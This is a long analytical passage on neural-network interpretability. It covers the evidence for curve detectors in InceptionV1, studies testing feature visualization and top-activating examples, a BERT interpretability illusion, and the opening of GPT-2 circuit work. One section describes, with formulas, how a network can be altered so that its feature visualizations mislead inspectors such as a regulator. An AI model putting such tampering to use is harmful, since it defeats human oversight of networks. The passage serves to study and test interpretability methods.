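The curve family was the natural place to apply the stricter test, because the group understood its neurons and weights and had a working substitute. They had planned to do this in the last of three articles on curves. The author contributions note in the second, *Curve Circuits*, mentions only a division between how the neurons behave and how they are built.

The third article is not on the thread's contents page, which ends with the April 2021 article on weight banding and still introduces the June article as the first of three. The thread's published evidence on curves in other networks therefore consists of the pictures from March 2020 and a few general remarks. The group wrote that every vision model it had explored in detail contained curve detectors, and that the combing effect recurred across many models, including some trained on Places365. The combing effect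 is stronger evidence because nobody would look for its short perpendicular lines when deciding whether a neuron detects curves, so its recurrence is harder to attribute to how the researchers chose their examples. But no article in the thread compared the tangent-curve weights of InceptionV1 with those of another network.

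## How much agreement between methods proves

No article in the thread matched the weights of the curve circuit in a second network, so the case for curve detectors comes from many methods applied to one network. Cammarata and colleagues relied on the general principle that a researcher who sees the same story from every perspective is unlikely to be missing something big. Philosophers have discussed versions of this principle since the nineteenth century, and some have more recently expressed it mathematically. How far it can be trusted depends on whether the methods would fail independently or for the same reason.

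### Consilience, robustness and microscopes

William Whewell, an English philosopher and historian of science, named this idea the "consilience of inductions" in *The Philosophy of the Inductive Sciences* (1840). It occurs when a hypothesis framed to explain one class of facts also explains a quite different class. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, explained both the orbits of the planets and the slow wobble of the Earth's axis. Whewell knew of no false hypothesis that had this kind of support. Einstein's theory has since replaced Newton's, although the two give nearly the same predictions for most purposes.

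Part of the curve study fits Whewell's description. The group could guess from images that these neurons detect curves, and then found that the weights leading into them trace an arc. The images did not guarantee that the weights would have this shape.

In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), the philosopher William Wimsatt called a thing robust if people can detect it in several independent ways, as they can both see and touch a table. He also described how agreement can mislead when the methods are not independent. Biologists had built several mathematical models of group selection, the idea that evolution can favour traits that help a group at a cost to its members. The models agreed that group selection should rarely matter, but they shared simplifying assumptions that put it at a disadvantage, so their agreement was not independent confirmation.

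Ian Hacking asked in *Representing and Intervening* (1983) why biologists trust what they see through a microscope. An electron microscope shows small dark spots in blood platelets, which might be artefacts of the instrument. A fluorescence microscope, which works by a different physical process, shows the same spots in the same arrangement. Hacking thought it would be an absurd coincidence if two unrelated processes kept producing the same false pattern. In another of his examples, which needs only one microscope, technicians draw a grid with labelled squares, shrink it photographically until it is too small to see, and make it in metal. Under the microscope they find the labels they drew, so they know the instrument shows what is there.

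Olah's hand-set network resembles the grid because he knew what was in it. The group applied feature visualization to its artificial neurons, which checks whether the method shows a curve when the neuron is a curve detector, but not whether it would also show a convincing curve for a neuron that does something else as well. Planting a weak second trigger in one curve neuron of a hand-set network would be a good test of that.

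### Counting the evidence

Probability theory can say how much a seventh method adds to six others. The strength of a piece of evidence is its Bayes factor, the probability of the result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds on the claim by the factor gives the new odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × BF₁ × BF₂ × … × BF₇.

A sceptic might give odds of 1 to 4, or a 20% probability, that a certain neuron detects curves. If each of the seven arguments would favour curves 90% of the time for a real curve detector and 30% of the time for any other neuron, each favourable result triples the odds. Seven favourable results multiply the odds by 3⁷ = 2,187, raising them to about 547 to 1, or a probability of 99.8%.

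These numbers are invented, and multiplying them is valid only if the arguments are independent given the truth about the neuron. This means that if the neuron is not a curve detector, one method failing must not make the next more likely to fail. If a single flaw causes both methods to fail, the second was certain to agree with the first, so its factor is 1.

If the seven arguments fall into three groups and each group counts once, the odds grow by a factor of only 3³ = 27. The sceptic then ends at about 7 to 1 in favour of the label, which leaves roughly one chance in eight that it is wrong. In a middle case, where the four extra arguments each contribute a factor of, say, 1.5, the sceptic ends at about 34 to 1.

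A greater variety of methods doesn't always help, either. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed this in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) with a model of instruments that may be worthless. In a simple version, an instrument works with probability *r* and then always reports the truth. Otherwise it gives a positive result with probability *a*, whatever the truth is. Two positive results multiply the odds on the hypothesis by

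- (1 + *r* / ((1 − *r*)*a*))² if they come from two different instruments
- 1 + *r* / ((1 − *r*)*a*²) if they come from the same instrument twice.

Suppose an instrument works with probability *r*, and a worthless one gives a positive with probability *a*. With *r* = 0.2 and *a* = 0.2, positives from two instruments multiply the odds of the hypothesis by 5.06, while two positives from one instrument multiply them by 7.25. A worthless instrument would give two positives in a row only once in 25 tries, so the second positive is good evidence that the instrument works. With *a* = 0.6, the factors are 2.01 and 1.69, so using two instruments is better. Using one instrument twice is better only when (1 − *r*)(1 − *a*) is greater than one half.

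In interpretability, the quantity to worry about is *a*, the chance that a method will produce something convincing even when it has failed to track the network. Leavitt and Morcos, in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, described a case where *a* was high. Many heatmap methods, which mark the parts of a photograph that supposedly drove a network's decision, gave nearly the same maps after researchers replaced the network's weights with random ones. The maps often resembled the output of a plain edge detector, and they looked right because people also consider edges important.

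*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the complaint to many other methods. Its title alludes to a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead fish. According to the paper, attribution, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights. It proposes testing each finding against explicit alternative accounts of the computation and stating the uncertainty.

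One such test for the curve detectors would be to repeat the study on an untrained copy of InceptionV1. *Curve Detectors* doesn't report this test. The main result would probably survive it, because random weights are very unlikely to produce ten neurons whose preferred orientations follow one another around a circle. But the control would have provided an estimate of *a*, which can't be estimated from successes alone.

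### What the seven arguments share

The seven arguments that Olah and colleagues offered overlap in what they depend on:

| Shared basis | Arguments that depend on it | An error that could affect all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Images that strongly activate the neuron | Feature visualization, dataset examples, joint tuning | A second trigger that excites the neuron only weakly |
| Stimuli that the researchers chose | Synthetic examples, and the comparison of the handwritten circuit with the original | A trigger that nobody thought to draw |
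| Labels of neighbouring neurons | Feature implementation, feature use, and the design of the handwritten circuit | A systematic mistake in reading optimized images and photographs |

Joint tuning belongs in the first row because it rotates photographs that already make the neuron fire. The third row isn't independent of the first, since the labels came largely from optimized images and top photographs.

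All seven arguments also assume the single neuron is the right unit to explain. If the network's real unit is a combination of neurons, as researchers who returned to the curve detectors in 2024 suspected, the account could be incomplete even if every argument succeeds. The same small team also did most of the looking and naming, so a shared expectation could affect every row.

Still, counting each row once would be too harsh. Feature visualization can build images that ImageNet doesn't contain, and photographs don't contain whatever the optimizer's regularization adds, so the two methods have different weaknesses. For 3b:379 the group also had Cammarata's blind labels and the weights. In the invented arithmetic, 3b:379 probably belongs nearer to 34 to 1 than to either extreme. The other nine curve neurons probably belong somewhat lower, because the group didn't sort photographs for them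 by hand.

The same arithmetic gives weaker support for claims about the rest of the network. The group had spent only a few minutes on some neurons, and in its overview of the early layers it suspected that only some of its neuron families were "real" and called many others categories of convenience. An optimized image and a few photographs belong to the same row, and with factors of 3 and 1.5 they move the sceptic from odds of 1 to 4 to roughly even odds. Olah and colleagues' confidence in this pair of methods is fair for someone who starts out thinking that most neurons are understandable, but whether they are was the question in dispute.

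### Errors that one method misses and another catches

Using several methods is useful in practice mainly because they can disagree. Leavitt and Morcos gave an example from the machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár, in which a neuron responds to random noise that looks like television static. An optimizer looking for the neuron's ideal input may instead produce a plain grey square.

This happens because of the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is a point with 150,528 coordinates. If each coordinate is random noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the most probable point is the origin, where every pixel is grey. But a random picture almost always lies at a distance of about √150,528, or 388, from the origin. Nearly all noise images therefore lie in a thin shell far from the most probable one, and the ideal input does not resemble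 them.

Someone who relied on feature visualization alone would call this neuron a detector of grey squares. The second method, looking at the photographs that excite the neuron, is meant to catch such errors. Here the photographs would show static, which clearly contradicts that label.

In the curve study, disagreements between methods were often the most informative results. The team used photographs to correct the label that drawings had suggested for 4a:406. When some images excited 3b:379 contrary to Cammarata's labels, the team checked them again for faint curves. If the study had reduced each neuron to a score, those images would have counted only as errors.

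In its overview of the early layers, the group also compared its own labels for mixed3b neurons with those from *Network Dissection*, which Bau and colleagues based on an overlap score. Many neurons that looked like detectors of curves, boundaries or eyes had weak scores and labels for something else, often an object that a network is unlikely to recognize at such an early layer. For example, the score matched neuron 372 best with cats, but the group thought that it detects whiskers pointing left.

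Suppose a cat covers 100 squares of an image and a whisker neuron fires on 10 of them and nowhere else. The score for "cat" (shared area divided by combined area) is 10/100 = 0.10, which is above the threshold of 0.04, so the neuron counts as a cat detector. If whiskers are not on the list of concepts, the neuron can't be given the more accurate label.

This is good evidence that a single number can mislabel neurons, and it weakens the assumption that a score is more rigorous than inspection. It is weak evidence about how often the group's own labels were right, because the group also looked at images to judge that neuron 372 detects whiskers, and the overview gives no count of how many labels differed. The score does have two advantages. Anyone who repeats the calculation will get the same answer, and someone could add whiskers to the list.

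### What the critics wanted instead

In October 2020, Leavitt and Morcos counted *Zoom In* among the studies that make claims "based solely on visualization or qualitative properties". This was unfair as a description of the curve work, because the June article had already plotted tuning curves and quantified purity. But they also listed the assumptions that a striking picture encourages, and this criticism applies better to the thread. People tend to assume that the picture is typical of the neuron, that the neuron has a well-defined part in the network's task, and that the rest of the network is like that neuron. The seven arguments test only the first assumption at length.

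They also warned that visual inspection can become a Rorschach inkblot test, in which researchers see what is already on their minds. They advised readers to be more sceptical the more intuitive a result feels, and an arc in the weights of a supposed curve detector feels very intuitive.

Jonas and Kording had tried something close to the group's strategy on their simulated processor, also using seven kinds of analysis. One plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen. Some transistors had smooth, strong tuning curves, much like those of neurons. But Jonas and Kording knew from the chip's design that the five transistors they displayed did not directly set that brightness. They thought the curves probably reflected differences between stages of the game. Another analysis traced the influence of one part of the chip on another. It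 found some true connections, but in one game it missed the link from the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, to the registers.

The chip study shows that each method can produce a plausible finding on its own. It does not show seven methods agreeing on something false, because the analyses did not all test one claim. They did share a weakness. All the recordings came from three games, and only while the games were starting up, so a method could easily mistake a peculiarity of that period for the function of a transistor. The curve detector work has a similar weakness, because all its photographs came from ImageNet.

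Researchers who want interpretability to help engineers find faults in AI systems complain more generally that the field presents hypotheses as conclusions. On this view, "this neuron detects dogs" is still a hypothesis after someone has looked at the neuron's optimized image and found that dog photographs excite it more than others do. It becomes a conclusion once someone removes the neuron and finds that the network can no longer recognize dogs, including unusual ones, but does everything else as well as before.

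They also object that a network has thousands of neurons and far more possible circuits, so an article that shows the most attractive few should allow for how many there were to choose from. In the invented example from earlier, a neuron that doesn't detect curves passes each test 30% of the time, so it passes seven independent tests about 0.02% of the time. Among 10,000 such neurons, about two would pass all seven by luck. If the seven tests amounted to only three independent ones, about 270 would.

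Cherry-picking is a serious concern for single neurons chosen for their pictures, but a weaker one for the curve detectors. They form a family in one layer, and their preferred orientations would not fall in sequence by luck. Readers can also check for cherry-picking in "An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1", where they can click on any neuron to see its weights to the 50 neurons it is most strongly connected to in the layers before and after.

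At least one of these critics accepts that the curve study leaves little room for doubt about how its neurons work. The remaining objection is that curves are too easy, because anyone would guess that edges make lines and lines make curves, while people use neural networks for problems whose solutions nobody can guess. Jonas and Kording had made a similar point about the brain. Guessing a model and testing it can work if the brain is simple, but may never arrive at the right model if it isn't. The high-low frequency detectors are a partial answer, because nobody in the group had expected them, but they too are simple in retrospect.

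According to Lee and colleagues, a claim that someone could use to debug a network needs a stable causal unit, interventions with predictable effects, and clear criteria for success or failure. This standard applies directly to the curve study. The Circuits thread proposed the neuron as the unit and described interventions, but mostly didn't carry them out. It was weakest on criteria, since Cammarata and colleagues didn't say how many images without a curve would have led them to drop the label.

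### The case for looking

Olah and Jermyn published their defence of qualitative research in March 2024, while working at the AI company Anthropic. Much of the essay criticises the alternative. It uses Anscombe's quartet, four small data sets that the statistician Francis Anscombe published in 1973. Each has eleven points, and all four have nearly the same means, spread and correlation. On a graph, one is a loose scatter around a line, one is a smooth curve, one is a straight line with a stray point, and one is a vertical column with a stray point. Anyone who saw only the summary numbers would think the data sets were alike.

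They complain that machine learning researchers define a metric, claim that it tracks some property of interest, and then measure it very carefully, which is wasted effort if the metric doesn't track the property. They give an example from their own work on a method for extracting features from a network's activations. The summary statistics for one variant looked very promising, and they learned that the statistics were misleading only when they inspected the features directly. The mislabelled neurons in mixed3b are the same kind of failure.

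They also argued that a young field needs observation because measurement is useful for choosing between a few known hypotheses but can't supply one that nobody has thought of. A physicist in the 1800s who compared theories of why the Sun shines would have missed nuclear reactions, however good the measurements were. By this reasoning, no test could have ranked high-low frequency detectors as a hypothesis before someone had noticed them.

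Olah and Jermyn used the term "signal of structure" for a pattern too complex to be noise or an artefact. They described it as an informal counterpart of statistical significance that needs no hypothesis in advance. They also argued that cherry-picking does not invalidate it, since the cells Hooke saw would be real even if he had looked at hundreds of uninteresting things first.

This answers the selection objection for the structure in the curve weights. The signal of structure rules out chance, but it doesn't rule out the danger that the seven arguments share a misreading.

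The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Leavitt and Morcos called intuition an indispensable first step, and Olah and Jermyn wanted quantitative work wherever researchers know what they are measuring. They differ over when a claim is ready for measurement. By Olah and Jermyn's reasoning, it is ready when only a few hypotheses are left, which was true of 3b:379 by June 2020. Cammarata and colleagues were by then choosing between curves, clocks, edges, angles and some rare second trigger. Their main figure for purity was 55%, lower than most readers would have guessed from the pictures.

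## 2020–2026: tests of feature visualizations and top-activating images

The evidence for 3b:379 started with optimized images and the photographs that excite the neuron most. For many other neurons in InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues had little else. They credited feature visualization with a "causal link" to a neuron's firing, and the 2017 article their method came from had made a stronger claim: "Optimization isolates the causes of behavior from mere correlations." From 2020 on, several researchers, many of them at the University of Tübingen in Germany, tested how well these claims hold.

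Feature visualization repeatedly changes an image to raise a neuron's activation, so the finished image does activate the neuron. This doesn't show that photographs activate the neuron for the same reason, or that a person who has studied the image can predict what the neuron will do.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on grass and 10 on magenta stripes that never appear in photographs. Its optimized image will show the stripes. Stripes do activate the neuron, but that fact is useless to anyone who wants to know how it responds to photographs, where it detects grass.

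### Guessing which photograph excites a neuron

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people can predict the behaviour of InceptionV1 neurons from pictures. In each trial, a participant saw reference images for one neuron, nine that excite it strongly and nine that do the opposite. The participant also saw two new ImageNet photographs, one from each extreme of the neuron's range, and had to pick the one that excites it. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

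Ten people took part in the first experiment. They were right 82% of the time with optimized images as references and 92% of the time with real photographs, which the researchers had included as a simple baseline. With photographs, they were also more confident and answered 3.7 seconds faster on average. Without any references, they did little better than guessing.

For both methods, these percentages are higher than the share of trials in which people knew the answer, because half of all guesses are right. If a person knows the answer in a share *k* of trials and guesses in the rest, the accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so *k* = 2 × accuracy − 1. On this rough model, people knew the answer in 64% of trials with optimized images and in 84% with photographs.

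A second experiment, with 23 people, found a wider gap, with 72% accuracy for optimized images and 91% for photographs. When Borowski and colleagues showed only one strongly activating reference image, accuracy fell to about 65% with an optimized image and 73% with a photograph. People who knew convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't. In the first experiment, accuracy differed only slightly between neurons whose pictures looked especially clear and neurons drawn at random, and the difference was not statistically significant. This slightly eases the concern about cherry-picking, though ten people are too few to rule out a modest difference.

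The result shows that optimized images carry information about neurons in the middle of the network, but it counts against the idea that they carry more than photographs do. A fair defense of the Distill work is that people can do the task as well by noticing correlations as by identifying causes. Nine photographs of dogs are enough to pick the dog out of a new pair, whichever part of the dog the neuron detects. Optimized images are supposed to identify that part, which this experiment didn't test.

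### Guessing what happens when part of the picture disappears

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) reasoned that someone who understands what causes a neuron to fire should be able to predict the effect of an intervention. They took a photograph that strongly excites a neuron and made two copies, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered in a uniform colour. In one copy, the square was placed where it lowered the activation most, and in the other, where it left the activation highest. Participants saw both copies and had to say which excited the neuron more.

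The researchers recruited 323 crowd workers in all, and the main experiment had 50 in each of five groups. One group had nine optimized images as references, produced with the diversity term. Another had nine photographs, a third had five photographs and four optimized images, and a fourth had photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. The last group had no references.

Accuracy was 68% with optimized images as references and 60% with no references. The other three kinds of reference gave 66% to 67%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the score with optimized images. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible, a rule that ignores the neuron, gave 63%. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points above the crowd workers, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

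Under the guessing model, optimized images raised the share of trials in which people knew the answer from 20% to 36%. Photographs produced nearly the same gain, so the data do not support the 2017 article's claim that optimized images have a special causal advantage. The mixed condition is most relevant to the Circuits thread, which relied heavily on optimized images and photographs together. In this experiment, the combination did no better than either kind alone.

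The size of the square is a better defence of feature visualizations here than the diversity term, which was already used to make the images. The square covers about a sixth of the picture, so it can hide a dog's head but can't separate an eye from the face around it. It is also about as wide as the receptive field of a neuron in mixed3b, so it would hide a clock's rim and numerals together.

The test also provides little evidence about curve neurons because Zimmermann and colleagues drew their neurons from nine layers but only two of the parallel branches, the 3 by 3 branch and the pooling branch. All the curve-related neurons of mixed3b are in another branch, so none of them could have been in the sample. Accuracy varied widely among the sampled neurons. People did well on one that appeared to prefer yellow and black, but worse than chance on one in an early pooling branch.

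Cammarata's blind sorting of 800 images was, in effect, the same kind of test on 3b:379, and his labels corresponded to the activations. He had long been familiar with that neuron, while the crowd workers spent between four and nine seconds on a trial. The two results are compatible, because a person can learn to predict a neuron's responses, but usually not from nine pictures in a few seconds.

### Newer networks and less extreme photographs

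InceptionV1 dates from 2014, and its neurons might be harder to interpret than those of better networks. A larger network has more neurons, so it might not need to pack several features into each one (superposition). Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the photograph-picking task on nine networks, from InceptionV1 with 6.8 million weights to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Two of the nine were trained on about 400 million captioned images instead of ImageNet's 1.3 million. The study covered 767 neurons and more than 1,900 participants.

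Accuracy with photographs as references was about 80% for every network. None was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the most recent designs were slightly harder. For every network tested with both kinds of reference, accuracy was again higher with photographs than with optimized images.

The usual settings for feature visualization were tuned on InceptionV1, which could have biased the comparison in its favor. So for each neuron, the researchers searched for the strongest diversity term that still produced images activating the neuron at least as strongly as the best photograph did. Optimized images were noticeably more useful for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary ResNet-50, as one would expect if adversarial patterns are part of what makes such images less useful. Photographs were still far more helpful for the adversarially trained network.

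Zimmermann and colleagues also ran a harder version of the task, which bears more directly on the Circuits thread. In the standard task, people choose between two photographs from opposite ends of the neuron's activation range. For two of the networks, ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on captioned images, the harder version kept the same references but took the two photographs from nearer the middle of the range, starting around the 99th percentile. Roughly 12,800 of ImageNet's training images excite a neuron more than a photograph at that level does. Accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs and fell close to chance when they were optimized images. Neurons that people had found easy in the standard task were not reliably easy in the harder one.

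Photographs at that level may excite a neuron for a different reason, which would make the harder task unfair. The researchers checked the distribution of activations and found a single hump that tapers off smoothly. This makes a different trigger less likely but doesn't exclude one, because two triggers can easily blend into one smooth tail.

This is the most serious of the human results for anyone who labels neurons from their top images. It suggests that such a label describes the top fraction of a percent of activations and may give a person almost no information about the rest. The June 2020 article had already addressed this problem for 3b:379 by sampling photographs from every level of activation, so the result doesn't undermine the claim that strong firing means a curve. The claim of purity is less secure, because a second trigger would most likely show up at weaker activations, where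 the 2023 participants also did poorly. The thread has no comparable evidence for the many neurons that nobody sampled this way.

### A network built to mislead

All three experiments tested whether people could use the optimized images, without questioning whether the images were accurate. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) asked whether the images themselves can be wrong, and began by building networks for which they are wrong.

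Their first construction, a "fooling circuit", relies on the fact that an image being optimized never looks like a photograph. It starts as noise and ends as a saturated pattern. They trained a small additional network to distinguish such images from photographs, which it did correctly 99.49% of the time. They attached it to the last layer of InceptionV1 and used its output as a switch.

Suppose the aim is a neuron that responds to feathers on photographs but whose optimized image shows a doughnut. The circuit needs an existing feather neuron F, an existing doughnut neuron D, and the classifier E, whose output is 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image under optimization. Two intermediate neurons, B and C, each pass on one signal and block the other, and the new neuron A adds them up. The blocking works by subtracting a constant larger than any activation of D or F, here 100, so that the ReLU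 returns zero:

| Input | D | F | E | B = max(0, D − 100E) | C = max(0, F + 100E − 100) | A = B + C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of feathers | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Photograph of a doughnut | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Image under optimization | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The activations in the table are invented, but the formulas come from the paper. During optimization, A equals D, so the optimized image shows a doughnut. On photographs, A equals F. Geirhos and colleagues gave every neuron in the last layer such a circuit and shuffled all the optimized images among the classes. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. By replacing D with a filter that contains a picture, they could make a neuron's optimized image show the Mona Lisa.

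The second construction needs no classifier. It adds a "silent unit" next to a normal one, whose filter combines the normal filter with a strong unrelated pattern and whose bias is so negative that it never fires on a training image. Let *p* be the amount of the normal pattern in an image and *q* the amount of the planted one, and suppose that on photographs *p* never exceeds 1 and *q* never exceeds 0.2. The altered neuron computes

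*p* + max(0, *p* + 10*q* − 3).

The second term is zero on any photograph, because *p* + 10*q* is at most 3, so the neuron behaves as before. The optimizer, however, pushes *p* far above its value on any photograph. Once *p* passes 3, the silent unit switches on, and increasing *q* then raises the activation five times as fast as increasing *p*, so the planted pattern dominates the image. The researchers used this method to give all 512 neurons in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly identical optimized images without changing the network's accuracy.

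Nobody tampered with InceptionV1, and the paper presents these manipulated networks as a proof of concept. They matter in practice if, for example, a regulator wants to inspect a company's network by looking at optimized images. They also show that an optimized image can cause a neuron to fire and still be unrelated to how the neuron responds to photographs.

Other methods in the thread would have caught both tricks. The photographs that excite neuron A show feathers, which contradicts the doughnut, and the weights into A lead back to a classifier that reads the raw pixels, which no account of a feather detector would include. In 3b:379, the photographs match the optimized image, and the large weights lead back to short curves. *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (2024), which Geirhos and colleagues cite, alters a network so that a neuron's top photographs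 change while its optimized image stays the same. Someone could presumably tamper with both at once, so a match between them isn't foolproof. Deliberate tampering is not the concern for a network that a research group trained itself in good faith.

### Do optimized images and photographs take the same route?

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether something like the feather-and-doughnut switch arises by accident in unaltered InceptionV1. They chose ten of the 1,000 categories at random, made ten optimized images for each category's output neuron, and compared the activations these images caused in every layer with those caused by photographs of the same category. If the optimized image for "cat" represents how the network processes cats, it should activate many of the same neurons as photographs of cats in the layers before the output.

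They measured similarity with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of two lists of numbers, and put it on a scale between two reference points. With *S* for the similarity of two photographs from the same category, *N* for two photographs from different categories, and *V* for a photograph and an optimized image of the same category, the score is

(*V* − *N*) / (*S* − *N*).

If *S* were 0.40, *N* 0.30 and *V* 0.31, the score would be 0.1. A score of 1 means that the optimized image is as similar to photographs of cats as those photographs are to one another, and a score of 0 means that it is no more similar to them than a photograph of a pizza is.

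The score was close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualizations do not explain how the network processes photographs.

The measurement is good evidence that the images are poor stand-ins for photographs, but the conclusion goes somewhat further. Photographs of one category share features that don't make the output neuron fire, such as the water around boats, and feature visualization is meant to leave these out. Even a perfect optimized image would therefore fall short of the reference point *S*. But an image with only the features that make the neuron fire should still score well above 0, at least in the middle layers where the parts of objects appear, and these images didn't.

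The test covers only output neurons, chosen because their function is known. More than 20 layers with many possible routes separate the pixels from an output neuron, whereas a curve neuron in mixed3b has only a handful of layers beneath it and much less room for an accidental switch. The attribution pictures for 3b:379 also suggest that photographs excite it through the short-curve inputs that its weights favour. The test therefore does not undermine the curve result. It casts more doubt on the thread's labels for late-layer neurons, which relied on optimized images and are hardest to check with drawn stimuli.

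A direct version of the check for 3b:379 would compare the mixed3a activations for the neuron's optimized image with those for its top photographs, which would take little compute. The match is unlikely to be perfect, because the optimized images have bright opposing colours and combing.

### What the highest point of a function reveals

*Don't trust your eyes* ends with a mathematical argument that no improvement to the method can make feature visualization reliable for networks in general. If *f*(*x*) is a neuron's activation on an image *x*, the ideal feature visualization finds the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with those values, *f*_max and *f*_min. The question is how well anyone could predict *f*(*x*) for a new image from these four pieces of information.

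There is always a lazy strategy, which is to predict the halfway value every time. It can't be wrong by more than

(*f*_max − *f*_min) / 2.

The theorem is that no strategy can guarantee a smaller error, even for someone who knows that *f* is a neural network or that *f* never decreases as its inputs increase. For every strategy, some function of the same kind has exactly the same visualization and makes the strategy err by at least that much.

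The proof needs only two functions of a number between 0 and 1. Both have a minimum of 0 at 0 and a maximum of 1 at 1. The first stays at 0 until 0.5 and then rises in a straight line. The second starts rising immediately, reaches 1 at 0.5 and stays there. At 0.5, the first function is therefore 0 and the second is 1. Both have the same visualization, so a viewer has to make the same prediction for both and will be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. The example also rules out the more modest aim of predicting whether the value for an image is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

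Guarantees are possible only when the viewer already knows a great deal about *f*, for example that it is a straight line in one variable. Knowing a limit on how fast the activation can change with the image also helps, but only if the limit is strict. The streaks in the June 2020 heatmaps suggest that curve neurons would not meet a strict limit.

Geirhos and colleagues point out that the theorem is consistent with the earlier experiments, in which people did better than chance with optimized images. The theorem excludes only a guarantee, and people's expectations can still happen to suit the neurons that training produces. Nobody has a way to know in advance which neurons those are. The researchers leave open whether ordinary training tends to avoid the cases where people's expectations fail, but they offer one preliminary clue. Among 84 neurons of InceptionV1, people did better on those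 where the optimizer's first few steps followed a straighter path (a rank correlation of −0.36 between the bend in the path and people's scores), which may mean that simpler neurons are easier to interpret.

The theorem is a sound argument against relying only on the extremes of a neuron's response, a point *Curve Detectors* had already made in words. It is too broad to count against the curve study. Geirhos and colleagues note that their reasoning extends to a neuron's top five or ten photographs, and without assumptions about the function it would extend to any finite set of measurements, including every tuning curve in neuroscience. Scientists fill the gaps between measurements by assuming some regularity and then testing it. The drawn curves tested 3b:379 in this way at many orientations and radii, and the neuron's weights constrain its response to images nobody has tried.

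The paper's practical advice is milder than its title. The researchers recommend using feature visualization to explore a network but not to confirm a claim, and always with other methods such as dataset examples. They note that Olah and colleagues also advised this.

### Top examples from a different collection

Dataset examples held up fairly well in these tests. They helped people more than optimized images did, and by definition they are photographs that the network processes as photographs. Their weakness is that they depend on the dataset they are drawn from. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found this problem by accident while studying BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and described it in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021).

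"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" (2021) examined the ten sentences that most activated each neuron in the model's final layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a Quora dataset were questions about the meaning of songs, which alone would suggest that the neuron responds to songs. But the top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from a collection of novels showed characters taking a document from a briefcase or a business card from a pocket.

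The researchers then checked whether neuron 221 was unusual, using four collections with about 625,000 sentences in total. Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it came from the top of a neuron's range or from a random draw:

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets judged | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
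| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

The sentences that activated a neuron most strongly nearly always had something in common, so the patterns were not imagined. But a neuron had on average 2.5 different patterns across the four text collections, and random mixtures of neurons looked as meaningful as single neurons.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to geometry. The model places similar sentences close together in activation space, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region. Similarly, the ten people who live furthest north in a country probably share a village and a dialect, while the ten furthest north in another country share a different village and dialect. They resemble one another because neighbours do, not because latitude encodes village or dialect, and the same holds for any other direction on the map.

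Some directions did have a stable meaning. The researchers divided each collection into five groups by a neuron's activation and looked for words whose frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% showed one in all four collections. Most of the trends therefore depended on the collection as well as the model.

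The defence of the vision work begins with the rotation test by Bau and colleagues, which found single neurons in an image classifier to be special in a way that BERT's were not. But the test does not show how a neuron's label would change with another collection of images.

The evidence for curve detectors depends less on the choice of dataset. In June 2020, 3b:379 responded to the same shape in curves drawn by programs, which contained no clocks or lawns and reflected none of the habits of photographers. A label that came from the geometry of ImageNet would probably not have held for these drawings, and analyzing the weights requires no image collection. But if 3b:379 also responds to something common in X-rays or satellite pictures and rare in ImageNet, neither the drawings nor Cammarata's 800 images would have revealed it.

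## 2021–2026: from informal agreement to measured causal tests

Optimized images and the photographs that most excite a neuron show what it responds to, but not what the network would lose without it. Edits to the network could show this, but the Distill group had mostly planned them rather than carried them out. From 2022 on, researchers who claimed to have found a feature or a circuit increasingly made such edits and reported the result as a number. Most of this work was on language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word). A researcher can remove a component and measure how much worse the predictions become.

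### A circuit in GPT-2

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The model gives a higher probability to the correct name, here "Mary", than to the other name in 99.3% of such sentences. Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Some of these heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others steer attention away from that name, and a third group, the name movers, copies the remaining name to the output.

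A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, which it converts into a probability. Wang and colleagues measured performance, *F*, as how much the right name's logit exceeded the wrong name's, on average. For the whole model *F* was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name.

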